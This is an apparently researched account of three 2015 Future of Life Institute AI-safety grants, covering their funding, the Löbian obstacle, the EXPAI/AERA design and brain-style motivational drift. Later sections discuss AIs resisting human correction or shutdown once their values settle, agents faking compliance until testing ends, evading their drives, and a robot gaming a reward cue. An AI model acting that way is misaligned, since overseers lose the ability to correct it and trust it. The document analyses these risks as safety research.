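# The 2015 Future of Life Institute grants for AGI design, brain-style motivation and rationality training, and what became of them

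## The 2015 grant round and the three projects

In 2015 the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit then about a year old that works to reduce large-scale risks from new technologies, ran the first competitive grant round for research on keeping artificial intelligence safe and beneficial. Nearly 300 teams applied and 37 won grants. Most of the winners proposed work that fell clearly within computer science, law or economics, such as proving software correct or deciding who is liable when an autonomous machine does harm. Three of the winning proposals were more unusual. Bas Steunebrink, of the Swiss AI laboratory IDSIA, wanted to teach a self-improving machine to be safe through experience. Seth Herd, of the University of Colorado, wanted to study the dangers of brain-style motivation before anyone built a machine that had it. Anna Salamon, of the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR),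 a nonprofit that teaches reasoning skills, wanted to train AI researchers to think better.

All three projects were motivated by a concern with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning an AI system able to learn and perform most of the intellectual tasks a person can. Nobody had built one. Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its designers or users intend. A cognitive architecture is a fixed design for a whole mind, which specifies how perception, memory, goals, learning and action fit together. Recursive self-improvement means that a system improves itself in ways that also make it better at improving itself further. A chess program that extends its own list of openings only gets better at chess, while a program that improves its own method of learning also gets better at making further improvements. This makes alignment harder because the designers' precautions have to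 survive every change the system makes to itself. The computer scientist Ramana Kumar, another winner in the round, wrote in his project summary in the Future of Life Institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched* that a safe agent should modify itself only if it can trust the modified agent to take only safe actions.

AI in 2015 was far from any of this. In *The Top A.I. Breakthroughs of 2015*, Mallah (2015) listed a neural network that could play several Atari games, a program that matched the average American 11th-grader on geometry questions from a college-entrance test, and a robot that learned to screw caps on bottles. He called such systems "still quite narrow".

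### Where the money came from

The round grew out of a conference that FLI held in San Juan, Puerto Rico, from 2 to 5 January 2015. The organising committee included the three founders of the AI company DeepMind and Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook. The organisers kept the press out so that people could talk freely. The schedule in the Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) lists a session on how and when researchers might create human-level AI, with whole brain emulation among the possible routes. Joscha Bach, who builds cognitive architectures, was on the panel. Another session, with Elon Musk among the speakers, covered the "intelligence explosion", or runaway recursive self-improvement. Brain-like and self-improving machines were therefore ordinary topics at the meeting that launched the grant programme, though they may have seemed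 exotic in most computer science departments.

The meeting's participant list, the Future of Life Institute's *The Future of AI* (2015), includes 14 of the 37 people who later led funded projects, among them Russell and the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, but not Steunebrink, Herd or Salamon.

Musk's gift of $10 million followed within days. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge announced it on 15 January (CSER 2015). Musk said he had been persuaded by the number of leading AI researchers who thought safety important, many of whom had just signed an open letter from FLI calling for safety research. FLI set aside about $6 million for a first wave of grants and kept the other $4 million for whichever areas later looked most promising. These were large sums for the field. GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015) put the annual budgets of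 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, two of the few organisations already working on the problem, at about $1 million each. The first wave was therefore about equal to the two institutes' combined budgets for three years.

The Open Philanthropy Project, now called Coefficient Giving (Coefficient Giving, 2025), joined as a second funder while the competition was under way. Its staff had followed the applications closely and concluded that $6 million would leave a number of promising proposals unfunded, so they added $1,186,000 (Open Philanthropy, *Future of Life Institute grant*, 2015).

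The extra money also made it easier for FLI to fund short projects. Musk had required FLI to pay out his $6 million evenly, $2 million in each of three years. One-year projects would draw only on the first year's money, so accepting them would have left money unspent in later years. Open Philanthropy's grant could cover the short projects. Its staff also asked a number of applicants to spread their plans over more years, and many agreed.

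FLI has published more than one total for the round. In July 2015 it planned to award about $7 million, close to the $7,186,000 that the two funders had made available. The Future of Life Institute's *2015 Annual Report* (2016) gives the amount awarded as $7.1 million, but the 37 recommended grants it lists add up to $6,704,830. The Future of Life Institute's *2015 AI Safety Grant Program*, its current page about the round, gives $6.5 million. FLI does not explain why the totals differ. It only recommended grants; a fund at the Silicon Valley Community Foundation paid them, usually a year at a time, and later instalments depended on a project's success. A few projects that ended early or spent less than planned could account for the gap of about $200,000 between the listed grants and the current figure.

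### How the panel chose

FLI limited the competition to research on making AI more robust or beneficial and excluded work aimed at making it more capable. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Grants RFP Overview* (2015), it gave priority to research that would help keep AI safe even if AI far surpassed its abilities at the time. Reviewers rated each proposal by its expected benefit per dollar. They were to multiply a project's chance of success by its importance if it succeeded, so a project that was unlikely to succeed could still win if it was important enough. FLI also wanted to pay for work that would otherwise go undone. It told applicants that a good candidate for its grants would generally be a poor candidate for funding from the National Science Foundation, the American military's research agency or a corporate laboratory.

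Those rules left a good deal of room for speculative work on AGI. Salamon's project fell under a different category, conferences and education. FLI expected to spend very roughly 15% of the money on education, for example on summer and winter schools for AI graduate students. It recommended four conference and education grants, including Salamon's, which totaled $448,807, or just under 7% of all recommended funding.

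The selection had two stages. Applicants for project grants submitted a summary of 300 to 500 words by 1 March. Tegmark (2015) reported in *AI grant results* that FLI received about 300 applications requesting some $100 million in total, and invited roughly the strongest quarter to submit full proposals by 17 May. Each full proposal ran to at most 15 pages and covered a project of up to three years. Outside experts reviewed the proposals confidentially, a panel met in late June to choose the winners, and FLI announced them on 1 July. About one in eight applicants received a grant, as did about half of those who reached the second stage.

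Open Philanthropy, which helped fund the grants, also had one of its scientific advisers, Dario Amodei, on the review panel. In a 2017 review of the results, it estimated that about eight of the 37 winners had been below the funding cutoff when it decided to contribute. It did not name them, so outsiders cannot tell whether any of the three projects got its grant because of Open Philanthropy's money.

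Between the two stages, FLI pressed the finalists to ask for less money. It wrote that it expected requests for $250,000 to succeed much more often than requests for $500,000, and requests for $100,000 to succeed significantly more often still. Open Philanthropy summarised the message as advice that proposals under $100,000 were more likely to succeed. The awards look consistent with the letter. Apart from $1.5 million for a research centre under Bostrom, the largest grant was $342,727. The median of all 37 grants was $125,000, and five, including Herd's, were between $98,000 and $101,000. Some of the clustering near $100,000 may instead be due to the original call, which had already given about that amount as the lower end for a project grant.

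Open Philanthropy thought the pressure on budgets had done some harm. Applicants had to write long proposals for modest sums, which made applying less worthwhile, and some strong proposals from leading institutions were withdrawn between the stages. Its staff suspected that this was part of the reason why deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks on large amounts of data, was "somewhat under-represented" among the winners. This was a guess, because they had not been able to ask the people who withdrew. The shortage is visible in the 37 project titles, only one of which mentions a deep network. Deep learning went on to produce nearly all of the leading AI systems of the following decade. Compared with those systems, the projects of Steunebrink, Herd and Salamon look further from the mainstream than they did among the other 2015 grants.

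Open Philanthropy's staff also saw value in variety, because they thought the field was too young for anyone to be confident about which lines of research would matter once AI became powerful enough to be dangerous. They hoped the round would bring in people from different backgrounds and widen the range of approaches, and they were pleased that the proposals differed from one another and from earlier safety work. They also worried that talented applicants might give up on the subject if rejected, which was a reason to fund more good proposals and not only the few best.

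They did favour some research topics, though with low confidence: making a system's reasoning open to inspection, keeping it reliable in unfamiliar conditions, getting it to estimate its own uncertainty, and forecasting the course of AI. They also saw value in early attempts to have machines learn what people want. None of the three projects fits squarely into any of these areas. The argument for funding them was that the grants should support a broad range of work, which means accepting that some of it will lead nowhere. Open Philanthropy named this as the most significant risk of its grant and considered it a risk of the whole field at the time.

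### Three bets on the design of a mind

The Future of Life Institute's published project abstracts describe what each investigator promised to deliver: *Experience-based AI (EXPAI)* for Steunebrink, *Stability of Neuromorphic Motivational Systems* for Herd, and *Specialized rationality skills for the AI research community* (2023) for Salamon.

| Investigator | Institution | Amount recommended | Promised result |
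|---|---|---|---|
| Bas Steunebrink | IDSIA, Switzerland | $196,650 | A widely applicable method for controlling the growth of "experience-based AI" (EXPAI), meaning systems that change themselves in small reversible steps and keep the changes that experience supports |
| Seth Herd | University of Colorado | $98,400 | Tests, in a highly simplified environment, of whether a brain-style system's motivations and concepts stay stable as it learns |
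| Anna Salamon | Center for Applied Rationality | $111,757 | A workshop in 2016 for 45 of the most promising AI students, and continued contact with them afterwards |

The three grants come to $406,807, about 6% of the round whichever total one uses. Open Philanthropy was somewhat surprised that many of the round's projects were to run for three years on about $60,000 a year, less than it would expect a single graduate student to cost. Even at $60,000 a year, the three grants together would have paid for less than seven years of one student's time.

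FLI did not treat the three projects as a group, but Steunebrink, Herd and Salamon each bet on the design of a whole mind. Steunebrink's was an artificial mind that would grow by testing small changes to itself. Herd's was an artificial mind with a motivational system modelled on the human one. Salamon bet on human minds, those of the researchers who would have to solve the alignment problem. Much of the technical work in the round instead started from existing machine-learning systems and tried to improve them in some specific way. Percy Liang at Stanford wanted systems that could detect when their underlying assumptions had failed, and Fuxin Li at Georgia Tech wanted a measure of how far to trust an image-recognition network on a new picture. Results like these stay useful for as long as people build systems that learn from data and make predictions, whatever their internal design.

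The boundary is a little blurred. Kumar, and Benja Fallenstein at MIRI, also studied entire agents, including agents that reason about later versions of themselves. But they used toy models and formal logic, hoping for results that would hold for capable agents in general, and did not commit to any account of how a working mind is put together. Steunebrink did commit to one, and he presented his project as an alternative to their proof-based research.

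A method for controlling the growth of EXPAI systems is directly useful only if somebody builds EXPAI systems powerful enough to need it. Herd's tests matter most if developers copy the brain's way of choosing goals. He argued that they might well do so, because the approach would be useful and much of the design was already available from neuroscience. Salamon's project depended on a workshop changing how people reason, and on those people going on to work where better reasoning made a difference, whatever kind of AI developers built.

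## The case for raising a safe self-improving machine instead of proving it safe

Steunebrink's project on experience-based AI (EXPAI) aimed to make a self-improving machine trustworthy by starting with a simple one and teaching and testing it as it grew. The project came out of his disagreement with most researchers, who, as he saw it, relied on mathematical proof. Either the designers would prove in advance that the system would respect certain limits, or the system would have to prove that a change to itself was good before making it. Steunebrink thought such proofs could not make a machine trustworthy in the real world.

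### The Gödel machine and the Löbian obstacle

The purest proof-based design is the Gödel machine, which Jürgen Schmidhuber, a senior colleague of Steunebrink's at IDSIA, proposed in the 2000s. He and Steunebrink had written two papers on how one might build it, but by 2013 nobody had. *Bounded Recursive Self-Improvement* (Nivel, Thórisson and colleagues, 2013), a technical report that both men co-wrote, divides the machine into two parts. A solver works on the machine's tasks, while a searcher looks for a better version of the machine's program. The searcher installs a new version only after proving that doing so will score higher than continuing to search. The score comes from a utility function, a numerical measure of success that the designers supply at the start. The proof must also cover every later rewrite that the new version will make.

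The need to vouch for later rewrites leads to a logical problem that researchers call the Löbian obstacle, which is whether an agent can trust its successors if trust requires proof. Contributors to LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI, say that an agent "tiles" when it creates similar or slightly better versions of itself, which then do the same.

Suppose an agent reasons in a formal system T, a set of axioms and rules strong enough for ordinary arithmetic, and acts only when it has a proof in T that the action is safe. It considers building a faster successor that follows the same rule. It cannot check the successor's future actions one by one, because the point of a better successor is to find actions the agent could not find itself. It knows only that the successor will have a proof in T that whatever it does is safe. To approve the successor, the agent must therefore prove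 in T that, for every possible action, if T proves the action is safe, then it is safe.

Löb's theorem, which the logician Martin Löb proved in 1955, rules this out. It states that T can prove "if T proves P, then P is true" only if T can already prove P. If T could prove, for every action, that a proof of the action's safety means the action is safe, then T would also prove every action safe, including the dangerous ones. A sound T therefore cannot give the general guarantee that the agent needs. The agent could instead build a successor that reasons in a weaker system, one whose soundness T can prove. But that successor would face the same problem with its own successor, so each generation would reason in a weaker system than the one before.

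### Three objections to proof

In *Growing Recursive Self-Improvers* (2016), Steunebrink, Kristinn Thórisson of Reykjavik University and Schmidhuber gave three objections to relying on proof, one of which was the Löbian obstacle. Another was that a proof that a system will behave well depends on assumptions about the system and its surroundings, and the real world is too complex, and too much of it is hidden, for those assumptions to be accurate and complete. When the system meets a situation its designers did not foresee, the proof no longer applies and nobody knows what the system will do.

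They also objected that research on proof mostly skipped the hard part, which was explaining where good proposals for change would come from. It dealt with whether an agent could prove a given change safe. A Gödel machine would need either very powerful axioms, which its designers would need great foresight to choose, or a search too long to finish in practice.

In a footnote, Steunebrink and his co-authors added what may be the most serious safety worry. A proof-based system checks each change against its original utility function, so it will preserve any mistake the designers made in that function through every rewrite. They assumed that designers would be well-meaning but "not perfectly wise", so they wanted a system whose requirements people could correct as they learned more.

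The objection about assumptions is strong against proofs that a whole agent will behave well in an open world, but weaker against proofs about parts of an agent. For example, engineers don't need to describe the world outside the computer to prove that a program never exceeds its memory. Steunebrink and his co-authors accepted this. They called their approach complementary to proof and expected that parts of an EXPAI system might be formally verifiable.

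The Löbian obstacle has turned out to be narrower than it looked. According to *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025), Stuart Armstrong pointed out in 2013 that it does not apply to agents that reason with probabilities, though he did not show that such agents would keep their properties from one version to the next. *Understanding Trust* sketches the first basic results showing that they do, for agents that maximise expected utility. This weakens the case for abandoning mathematical methods because of Löb's theorem, but it does not answer Steunebrink's other two objections, since an agent that reasons with probabilities still needs a usable description of the world and a source of good changes.

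### How an EXPAI system changes itself

EXPAI makes many small changes and treats each as provisional, rather than looking for one provably good rewrite. In *Bounded Recursive Self-Improvement*, a talk with the same title as the 2013 report, Steunebrink (2017) said that every change should be fine-grained, additive, tentative, rated over time and revertible.

The system starts from a seed, a small amount of knowledge that its designers write by hand. All its knowledge takes the form of granules, each of which links one event to another, such as "pressing this button opens that door". The system can run this granule forwards to predict that the door will open once someone has pressed the button, or backwards to turn the goal of opening the door into the smaller goal of pressing the button. It can chain granules together to predict further ahead or plan in several steps.

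A controller combines the granules with the system's goals to choose actions, following a procedure that the system cannot modify. When goals compete, the controller favours those with higher value and those based on more reliable granules. People supply the top-level goals, called drives, and the constraints, which are states that the system must avoid. They can revise both while the system is running, but the system cannot delete them. Any system with constraints must also have a drive to keep its knowledge of the world up to date, because it could otherwise avoid noticing a violation by not checking for one.

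Before acting on a subgoal, the system simulates the consequences and checks them against its requirements and its other commitments. AERA (Autocatalytic Endogenous Reflective Architecture), the one working system that Steunebrink offered as an example of EXPAI, acts on a subgoal if it predicts no harm to any goal it is already pursuing. If it predicts a conflict, it chooses the more valuable goal.

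Surprise triggers learning. When a prediction fails, or a goal succeeds unexpectedly, AERA looks back through recent events for possible causes and creates new granules from them. Most of these guesses will be wrong. Nivel and colleagues gave each granule a reliability score to sort them out:

reliability = successful predictions ÷ (all predictions + 1)

The extra 1 in the denominator keeps a new granule from getting a perfect score after a single success. AERA compares the score with two thresholds. A granule that scores below the upper threshold can make only "silent" predictions, which the system checks but does not use. If the score falls below the lower threshold, the system deletes the granule.

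For illustration, we can assume an upper threshold of 0.70 and a lower one of 0.40 for the granule about the button and the door. The event that prompted the granule counts as its first success, as in Nivel and colleagues' worked example about buses.

| What happens | Successes / predictions | Reliability | Status of the granule |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robot sees someone press the button and the door open | 1 / 1 | 1/2 = 0.50 | Silent predictions only |
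| The same thing happens twice more | 3 / 3 | 3/4 = 0.75 | In use for planning |
| Five more successes | 8 / 8 | 8/9 = 0.89 | In use, with more weight |
| An electrician disconnects the button, and three predictions fail | 8 / 11 | 8/12 = 0.67 | Silent predictions only |
| Nine more failures | 8 / 20 | 8/21 = 0.38 | Deleted |

The robot never had to prove anything about the granule. While the granule was new, it could not affect the robot's actions, and once it had become wrong, it lost its influence after three failures. AERA also multiplies the reliability scores of all the granules in a chain, so a doubtful granule lowers the likelihood of every plan that includes it. For example, a plan that uses two granules with a reliability of 0.95 and one with 0.50 gets a likelihood of only 0.45.

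A long record of success could make the system slow to react to new failures. After 80 successes in a row, the granule would have to fail 34 times before its score dropped below 0.70. Nivel and colleagues noticed this problem, so AERA decides whether to suspend or restore a granule from a score recalculated over a fixed number of predictions.

The design answers Steunebrink's objection about search, because the system derives its changes from what it has just observed. It also avoids the Löbian obstacle, because the system never has to prove in advance that its future reasoning will be sound. It only has to track how well each granule has performed so far, which Steunebrink called a "backward-looking" proof of improvement.

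### The AERA dialogue experiments

AERA came out of an earlier European research project called HUMANOBS, which aimed to build humanoid agents that learn social skills by observation. The work was largely complete before FLI announced its grants, so it is evidence about whether Steunebrink's approach was reasonable, but not a result of the grant.

In a 2014 conference paper, *Autonomous Acquisition of Natural Language*, Nivel, Thórisson and colleagues reported two experiments in which an AERA agent named S1 learned to take part in a mock television interview. Two people conducted the interview over a kind of video call, where each saw the other as an animated figure across a table of objects. S1 received their recorded movements, the words picked up by a speech recogniser and information about their tone of voice. Its seed contained a few basic commands for moving and speaking, some categories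 of sensory data and a handful of goals, such as getting the interviewer to say "thank you", but no grammar.

In the first experiment, the interviewer asked the other person to move coloured cubes and spheres. S1 watched for about two and a half minutes, or some 17 turns of conversation, and could then play either role. In the second, the two people used a vocabulary of 100 words to discuss how to recycle objects such as a glass bottle and a newspaper. S1 needed about 20 hours of observation and some 8,000 turns for this task. It learned to take turns, point at things while talking about them, work out what "it" and "this" referred to, and give suitable answers.

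Both the 2013 report and the 2014 paper claim that S1 made no mistakes, but in a 2016 chapter on the same agent, Thórisson, Steunebrink and two colleagues counted four minor grammatical errors in 73 utterances. They did not explain the difference. Either result would be impressive for a system that had started without any grammar.

One episode suggests that S1 had learned more than a script. It had seen the interviewer interrupt when time was running out. Later, when S1 was the interviewer, the human deliberately answered the first questions at too much length, which S1 had never seen anyone do. S1 predicted that the interview would run over time and interrupted the human.

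Still, the test conditions were easy. S1 watched two of the system's developers and was then tested with one of them. The speech recogniser could output only the 100 permitted words. The 2016 chapter quotes two sentences from S1, and one of them, a question about plastic and glass bottles, appears word for word in the 2013 list of sentences the humans had used. Nivel and colleagues acknowledged that they had not shown AERA would scale to harder problems. Neither experiment tested safety. S1 had a time limit to respect, but no experimenter gave it a reason to break an important constraint to see whether it would.

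### Testing an agent while it grows

With the FLI grant, Steunebrink and his collaborators turned to how to teach and test such a system. They wanted a "test theory", a method that would let the people responsible for an agent gradually become confident that it understood what they wanted.

They made understanding central because they thought an agent without it would always be easy to fool. Their example was a type of image-recognition network that other researchers had tricked into labelling a few orange stripes as a baseball, with very high confidence. An agent that understood baseballs would notice that something was wrong and could at least report that it was unsure.

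*About Understanding*, a chapter by Thórisson, Steunebrink and colleagues in the conference volume *Artificial General Intelligence* (2016), defines understanding in a way meant to be testable. Under this definition, an agent understands something to the extent that it has complete and accurate knowledge of the thing's parts and how they relate to each other and to other things. The chapter proposes four tests, ordered from the weakest evidence of understanding to the strongest: whether the agent can predict the thing, achieve goals with it, explain it and re-create it.

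Bread dough shows why the order of the tests matters. Someone who has only watched a baker can predict that dough left in a warm place will rise. Getting it to rise by noon takes some knowledge of causes, because people can't work out what to change from a correlation alone. But people can also reach goals through lucky tricks, so the next test is whether they can explain that yeast gives off gas. The strongest evidence would be making a working leaven from flour and water. Thórisson and colleagues judged that, for the interview, S1 had clearly passed the first two tests but only partly passed the tests of explanation and re-creation.

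A test in this theory has five components: a set of requirements that define a task, an agent, pressure, a stakeholder who judges the result, and consequences. As a consequence of the test, the agent may move on to harder lessons, repeat earlier ones or be discarded. The stakeholder may also discover that the requirements were wrong and correct them.

Pressure is the most original of the five. Steunebrink, Thórisson and Schmidhuber proposed giving the agent tasks that it could complete only by coming close to breaking a constraint. The constraint could be specific to the task or permanent, such as not harming people. These tests would expose an agent that respects its constraints only when doing so is easy. Testers would begin with tasks where failure would do little harm. They would also watch how performance fell as they added noise or took away resources. A gradual decline is safer than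 a sudden collapse, but an agent that collapses suddenly can still earn trust if it warns people beforehand that its confidence is falling.

The third conference paper from the project, on a general theory of tasks, suggests how testers might measure pressure. It describes a task by its variables, the rules by which they change, and the states to reach or avoid. In its example, an agent must drive a vehicle 8 units in under 5 seconds, starting with 10 units of energy and finishing with some left. Full power uses up the energy within one second, and very low power takes almost ten seconds. By the paper's equations, an agent that holds its power constant will succeed at any setting between about 1.2 and 2.6. Cutting the energy supply to 6 units narrows that range to between 1.15 and 1.22, so a tester could make the task harder by a known amount. The paper gives only this toy example, and none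 of the three papers reports a test of AERA under pressure.

### From constraints to values

Steunebrink stressed that understanding a constraint does not make an agent respect it. He discussed this problem in Berkeley in June 2016, at a colloquium series on robust and beneficial AI hosted by the Future of Humanity Institute and MIRI, where much of the research on the Löbian obstacle took place. MIRI (2016) lists his talk alongside others by Stuart Russell, Paul Christiano and Jan Leike.

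In his slides *About Understanding and Values*, Steunebrink asked how an agent could come to hold values if its designers could not write down a perfect utility function. He answered that values begin as constraints that people impose, which may be vague at first. As the agent gradually learns how each constraint relates to the rest of the world, its understanding of the constraint becomes tied to everything else it knows. Changing the constraint's meaning would then create contradictions throughout the agent's knowledge. Contradictory plans do not work, so the system would tend to discard the granules behind them. The agent would also need a "meta-value" that favours keeping its values.

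He expected this to happen during a "sensitivity period" early in the agent's life, when it was open to new constraints. After that its values would settle, and it would resist even humans who gave it tasks that violated them. This makes the teacher very important, and Steunebrink suggested that there should probably be laws about who may teach "baby AGIs". In his 2017 talk he argued that only something at least as powerful as an AI can control it, so an AI that outgrows humans will have to control itself. Its values must therefore settle before it can stop people from switching it off, by force or persuasion.

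Steunebrink criticised proof-based systems for locking in any mistakes their designers made in the utility function. Raising a machine has the same problem, which he did not resolve, because values that settle and then resist human interference lock in the teacher's mistakes. People do get a period of teaching and testing in which to find the mistakes, and that may be a large advantage. But the period lasts only until the values settle, and someone has to recognise when an agent is ready.

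Consistency is also a weaker safeguard than it may seem. An agent taught not to deceive people might learn only that it should not say anything false, and conclude that misleading silence is fine. That reading could fit with everything else the agent knows, and avoiding contradictions would then protect it from change as much as it would protect the reading the teacher intended.

### Whether EXPAI improves itself recursively

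*Growing Recursive Self-Improvers* also contains an argument in eight steps that an EXPAI system is capable of recursive self-improvement. In his Berkeley slides Steunebrink called it a proof:

1. The world has regularities that a system can exploit and is not too deceptive or hostile, especially if a teacher protects the system early on.
2. Granules hold all the system's knowledge and skills, and determine its behaviour.
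3. The system learns by adding, deleting and compressing granules.
4. Curiosity leads it to set itself goals that fill gaps in its knowledge.
5. From steps 2 and 3, its learning amounts to thorough self-modification.
6. From steps 1 and 4, it continually gathers good experience.
7. From steps 5 and 6, it improves itself.
8. It does this throughout its life, always using its best current knowledge, so it improves itself recursively.

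Whether the conclusion is true depends partly on what counts as improving oneself. In EXPAI, only the knowledge changes, while the controller, the procedure for creating granules and the rule for rating them stay the same. Steunebrink and his co-authors replied that better knowledge improves later learning, because it helps the system choose better goals, pay attention to more useful events and so gain better experience. Similarly, a student who knows algebra learns physics faster, without any change in how the brain forms memories.

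That is real but limited recursive self-improvement. A Gödel machine could in principle replace its own method of searching for improvements, while an EXPAI system must keep the method its designers gave it. Step 8 shows at most that knowledge feeds back into learning. It does not show that the improvements keep getting larger or even continue, since the fixed parts may limit them. The word "bounded" in the title of the 2013 report reflects some of this. The limit is also part of the safety case, because people can rely on a controller that never changes.

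AERA's controller was somewhat less protected than this account implies. Nivel and colleagues wrote that the system must never be able to rewrite the way it manages its motivations. But they also listed ways for an overloaded system, or a second system supervising it, to save computing time, including lowering the priority of some drives. Because constraints are a kind of drive in AERA, an overloaded system could give a safety constraint less weight without rewriting anything. *Growing Recursive Self-Improvers* also concedes that careful programming cannot stop a sufficiently capable system from getting around its drives by altering its own hardware.

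Step 7 also has a gap, because thorough self-modification and good experience make improvement likely but do not guarantee it. S1, the one existing example, lacked the curiosity that step 4 requires. It learned only when something surprised it, which Nivel and colleagues named as a limitation. The experiments therefore show that adding and rating granules can work, but they do not demonstrate the full eight-step cycle.

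The argument depends heavily on the assumption that the world is "not too deceptive". Steunebrink had dismissed proofs because they rest on idealised assumptions about the world, and had asked for a system that would keep to its purpose even in adversarial conditions, yet his own argument works only if he assumes such conditions don't arise. His assumption is much milder than a full description of the environment, and the 2013 report states that in a very deceptive environment the system's changes to itself would be useless. Nivel and colleagues hoped that curiosity would help, since a curious system would run experiments to check its beliefs. That should work against bad luck or missing information, but an opponent who can see the experiments coming may behave well until they are over.

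Even when the world does not mislead the system, rare but serious mistakes are a problem because the reliability score treats all failures alike. A granule that makes 99 correct predictions and then causes a disaster on the hundredth still scores 99/101, or 0.98. Deleting the granule afterwards would not undo the disaster. Steunebrink's defences were to simulate each action beforehand and to give the system a long childhood in which the stakes were low. Simulation can reveal only dangers that the system's granules already represent, so the childhood would have to include most of the serious ones.

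Finally, a granule is scored on how well it predicts, and accurate predictions can serve harmful goals as well as good ones. Steunebrink and his co-authors drew this distinction themselves, separating "epistemological integrity", meaning that a change does not damage useful knowledge, from "action integrity", meaning that it does not lead to forbidden actions. The eight steps concern only epistemological integrity, and the researchers relied on testing for action integrity.

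But an agent can pass a test without holding the value the test is meant to measure. A capable agent might work out what the testers want and comply until the tests stop. Steunebrink was aware of this and wanted the testing done before the system became "capable of deception". Tests under pressure would also help, because an agent would have to give something up to fake a value. He also argued that testers need not rely on behaviour alone. People can read AERA's granules directly and see which events it links, which they could not do with an artificial neural network. In 2017 he criticised other proposals for treating AI as a black box.

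Being able to read the granules would be an advantage, though nobody showed that this could reveal a system's values. A deployed system might have thousands of granules, and its attitude to a constraint would depend on how they combined. Steunebrink's argument best supports watching and correcting an AI while it is still weak. It gives much less reason to think that people could tell when the AI no longer needed correcting.

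### What the project delivered

Revathi Kumar's profile for FLI, *AI Researcher Bas Steunebrink* (2016), lists four publications. Three are the papers on self-improvement, understanding and tasks, which all acknowledge FLI's support. They appeared in the proceedings of AGI-16, a conference on artificial general intelligence held in New York in July 2016. Steunebrink co-chaired the programme and co-edited the proceedings. Three reviewers read each of the 67 submissions, and the conference accepted 26 for talks and ten more as posters. The fourth publication is the 2013 report on AERA, which appeared more than a year before Steunebrink could have applied for the grant.

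He also spent a week working with Thórisson's group in Iceland and spoke at several meetings. Kumar said he and his colleagues had drawn up, but not yet published, requirements for making an EXPAI system understand ethical values and feel bound by them.

FLI's grant summary promised a widely applicable "EXPAI growth control methodology". None of these publications contains one. *Growing Recursive Self-Improvers* sets out the principles of the test theory and ends with a plan to develop it into a usable tool. In the October 2016 profile, Steunebrink was still working on what he called a pedagogy, which would cover what to teach an agent, in what order, and how to decide from its test results whether to go on. He said a lot of work remained. His slides from January 2017 repeat the principles and add the deadline for teaching, but contain no curriculum, no tests and no results from an agent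 that had gone through them.

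## The case for studying brain-style motivation before it is built

Steunebrink's design gave a machine drives that it could not delete and let its knowledge grow around them. In humans, learning also changes what people want. Babies want food, warmth and company, and by middle age many people also want money, a tidy garden or victory for a political party. Seth Herd and his collaborator David Jilk asked what would happen if engineers built a powerful AI whose wants grew in the same way.

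### Why engineers might copy the brain

Herd and Jilk spent the first year of the grant on theory, much of it in discussion. According to *AI Safety Research*, the Future of Life Institute's profile of the project, they thought that scientists understood the mammalian motivational system fairly well, so engineers could plausibly base an AGI on existing theories. Engineers would also have a practical reason to do so, because the system produces complex, goal-directed behaviour from relatively simple principles.

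Most AGI safety researchers, however, had assumed that an AGI would maximise a goal. *Goal Changes in Intelligent Agents* (2019), a book chapter by Herd, Read and colleagues including Jilk, explains how such a machine differs from a mammal. A goal-maximiser has an explicit goal, such as making as many diamonds as possible, and takes whichever action it predicts will best achieve that goal. A mammal pursues a mixture of goals, which are implicit in how strongly different outcomes reward it. If engineers built an AGI with a mammal's style of motivation, much of the existing safety theory would not describe it.

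Herd and colleagues wanted to start early because nobody could say how soon a machine with brain-style motivation might arrive. They pointed out that artificial networks were already close to human performance at some kinds of perception. Some computational neuroscientists think that general reasoning uses the same learning mechanisms as perception and movement, only arranged differently. If they are right, AGI could be close.

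The claim that scientists understand motivation well is disputable. Sarma, Hay and Safron (2017), in *AI Safety and Reproducibility*, argued that researchers should repeat the key experiments on the neuropsychology of human values before anyone designed an AI around them. Attempts to replicate published findings had often failed in several sciences, and experts still disagreed about whether emotions are inherited programs or mostly products of social learning. That doubt applies mainly to what people innately want. Herd's argument about drift depends on the theory of how rewards change behaviour, which has firmer support.

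### How a cue comes to be wanted for itself

A brain-style system begins with innate drives, which make some outcomes rewarding without learning. *Integrative Biological Simulation, Neuropsychology, and AI Safety* (2018) lists seven that one school of neuroscience attributes to all mammals: play, panic or grief, fear, rage, seeking, lust and care. When an outcome satisfies a current need, as food does for a hungry animal, part of the brain releases dopamine. This strengthens the connections behind the actions that led to the food, so the animal is more likely to repeat them.

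Dopamine cells respond mostly to surprise. A monkey's cells fire strongly at an unexpected sip of juice, react little to juice that the monkey fully expected, and fall quiet when expected juice fails to arrive. Neuroscientists call the difference between the reward an animal receives and the reward it predicted the reward prediction error. A simple rule shows how this error changes the value the animal has learned to expect:

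V ← V + α(r − V)

Here V is the learned value of a cue, meaning how much reward the animal expects after the cue, and r is the reward that follows. The term in brackets is the prediction error, and the learning rate α sets how much of it goes into the new value.

Suppose designers give a care-home robot an innate reward of 1 whenever it makes a resident comfortable. A green light on the resident's monitor always comes on just before the reward. The light's learned value, V, starts at 0, and the learning rate is 0.1.

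| Trial | Value of the light before | Prediction error | Value of the light after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.19 |
| 3 | 0.19 | 0.81 | 0.27 |
| 5 | 0.34 | 0.66 | 0.41 |
| 10 | 0.61 | 0.39 | 0.65 |

After ten trials the light is worth about 0.65 to the robot, almost two-thirds as much as the reward itself. According to Herd and colleagues, things that predict reward become rewarding in their own right, and people and animals then pursue them. If the robot finds a switch that turns on the light without helping anyone, it will learn to press the switch because it values the light. This is motivational drift, in which the robot comes to want something its designers never intended, even though the reward they set has not changed.

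In a system this simple, the drift would correct itself. Each time the light comes on and no reward follows, the prediction error is negative and the light loses a tenth of its value. The value of pressing the switch would rise to about 0.25 after nine or ten presses and then decline. But if a real reward still followed the light half the time, the light's value would stay around 0.5, and the robot would have a lasting reason to press the switch. Details like these determine how far a more capable system would drift.

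People appear to acquire lasting wants this way. Herd and colleagues mention learning to like mushrooms, switching political sides and collecting stamps while neighbours go hungry. They also recognised that the ability is useful. People aren't born wanting money, but they learn to pursue it without working out each time that it will eventually buy food.

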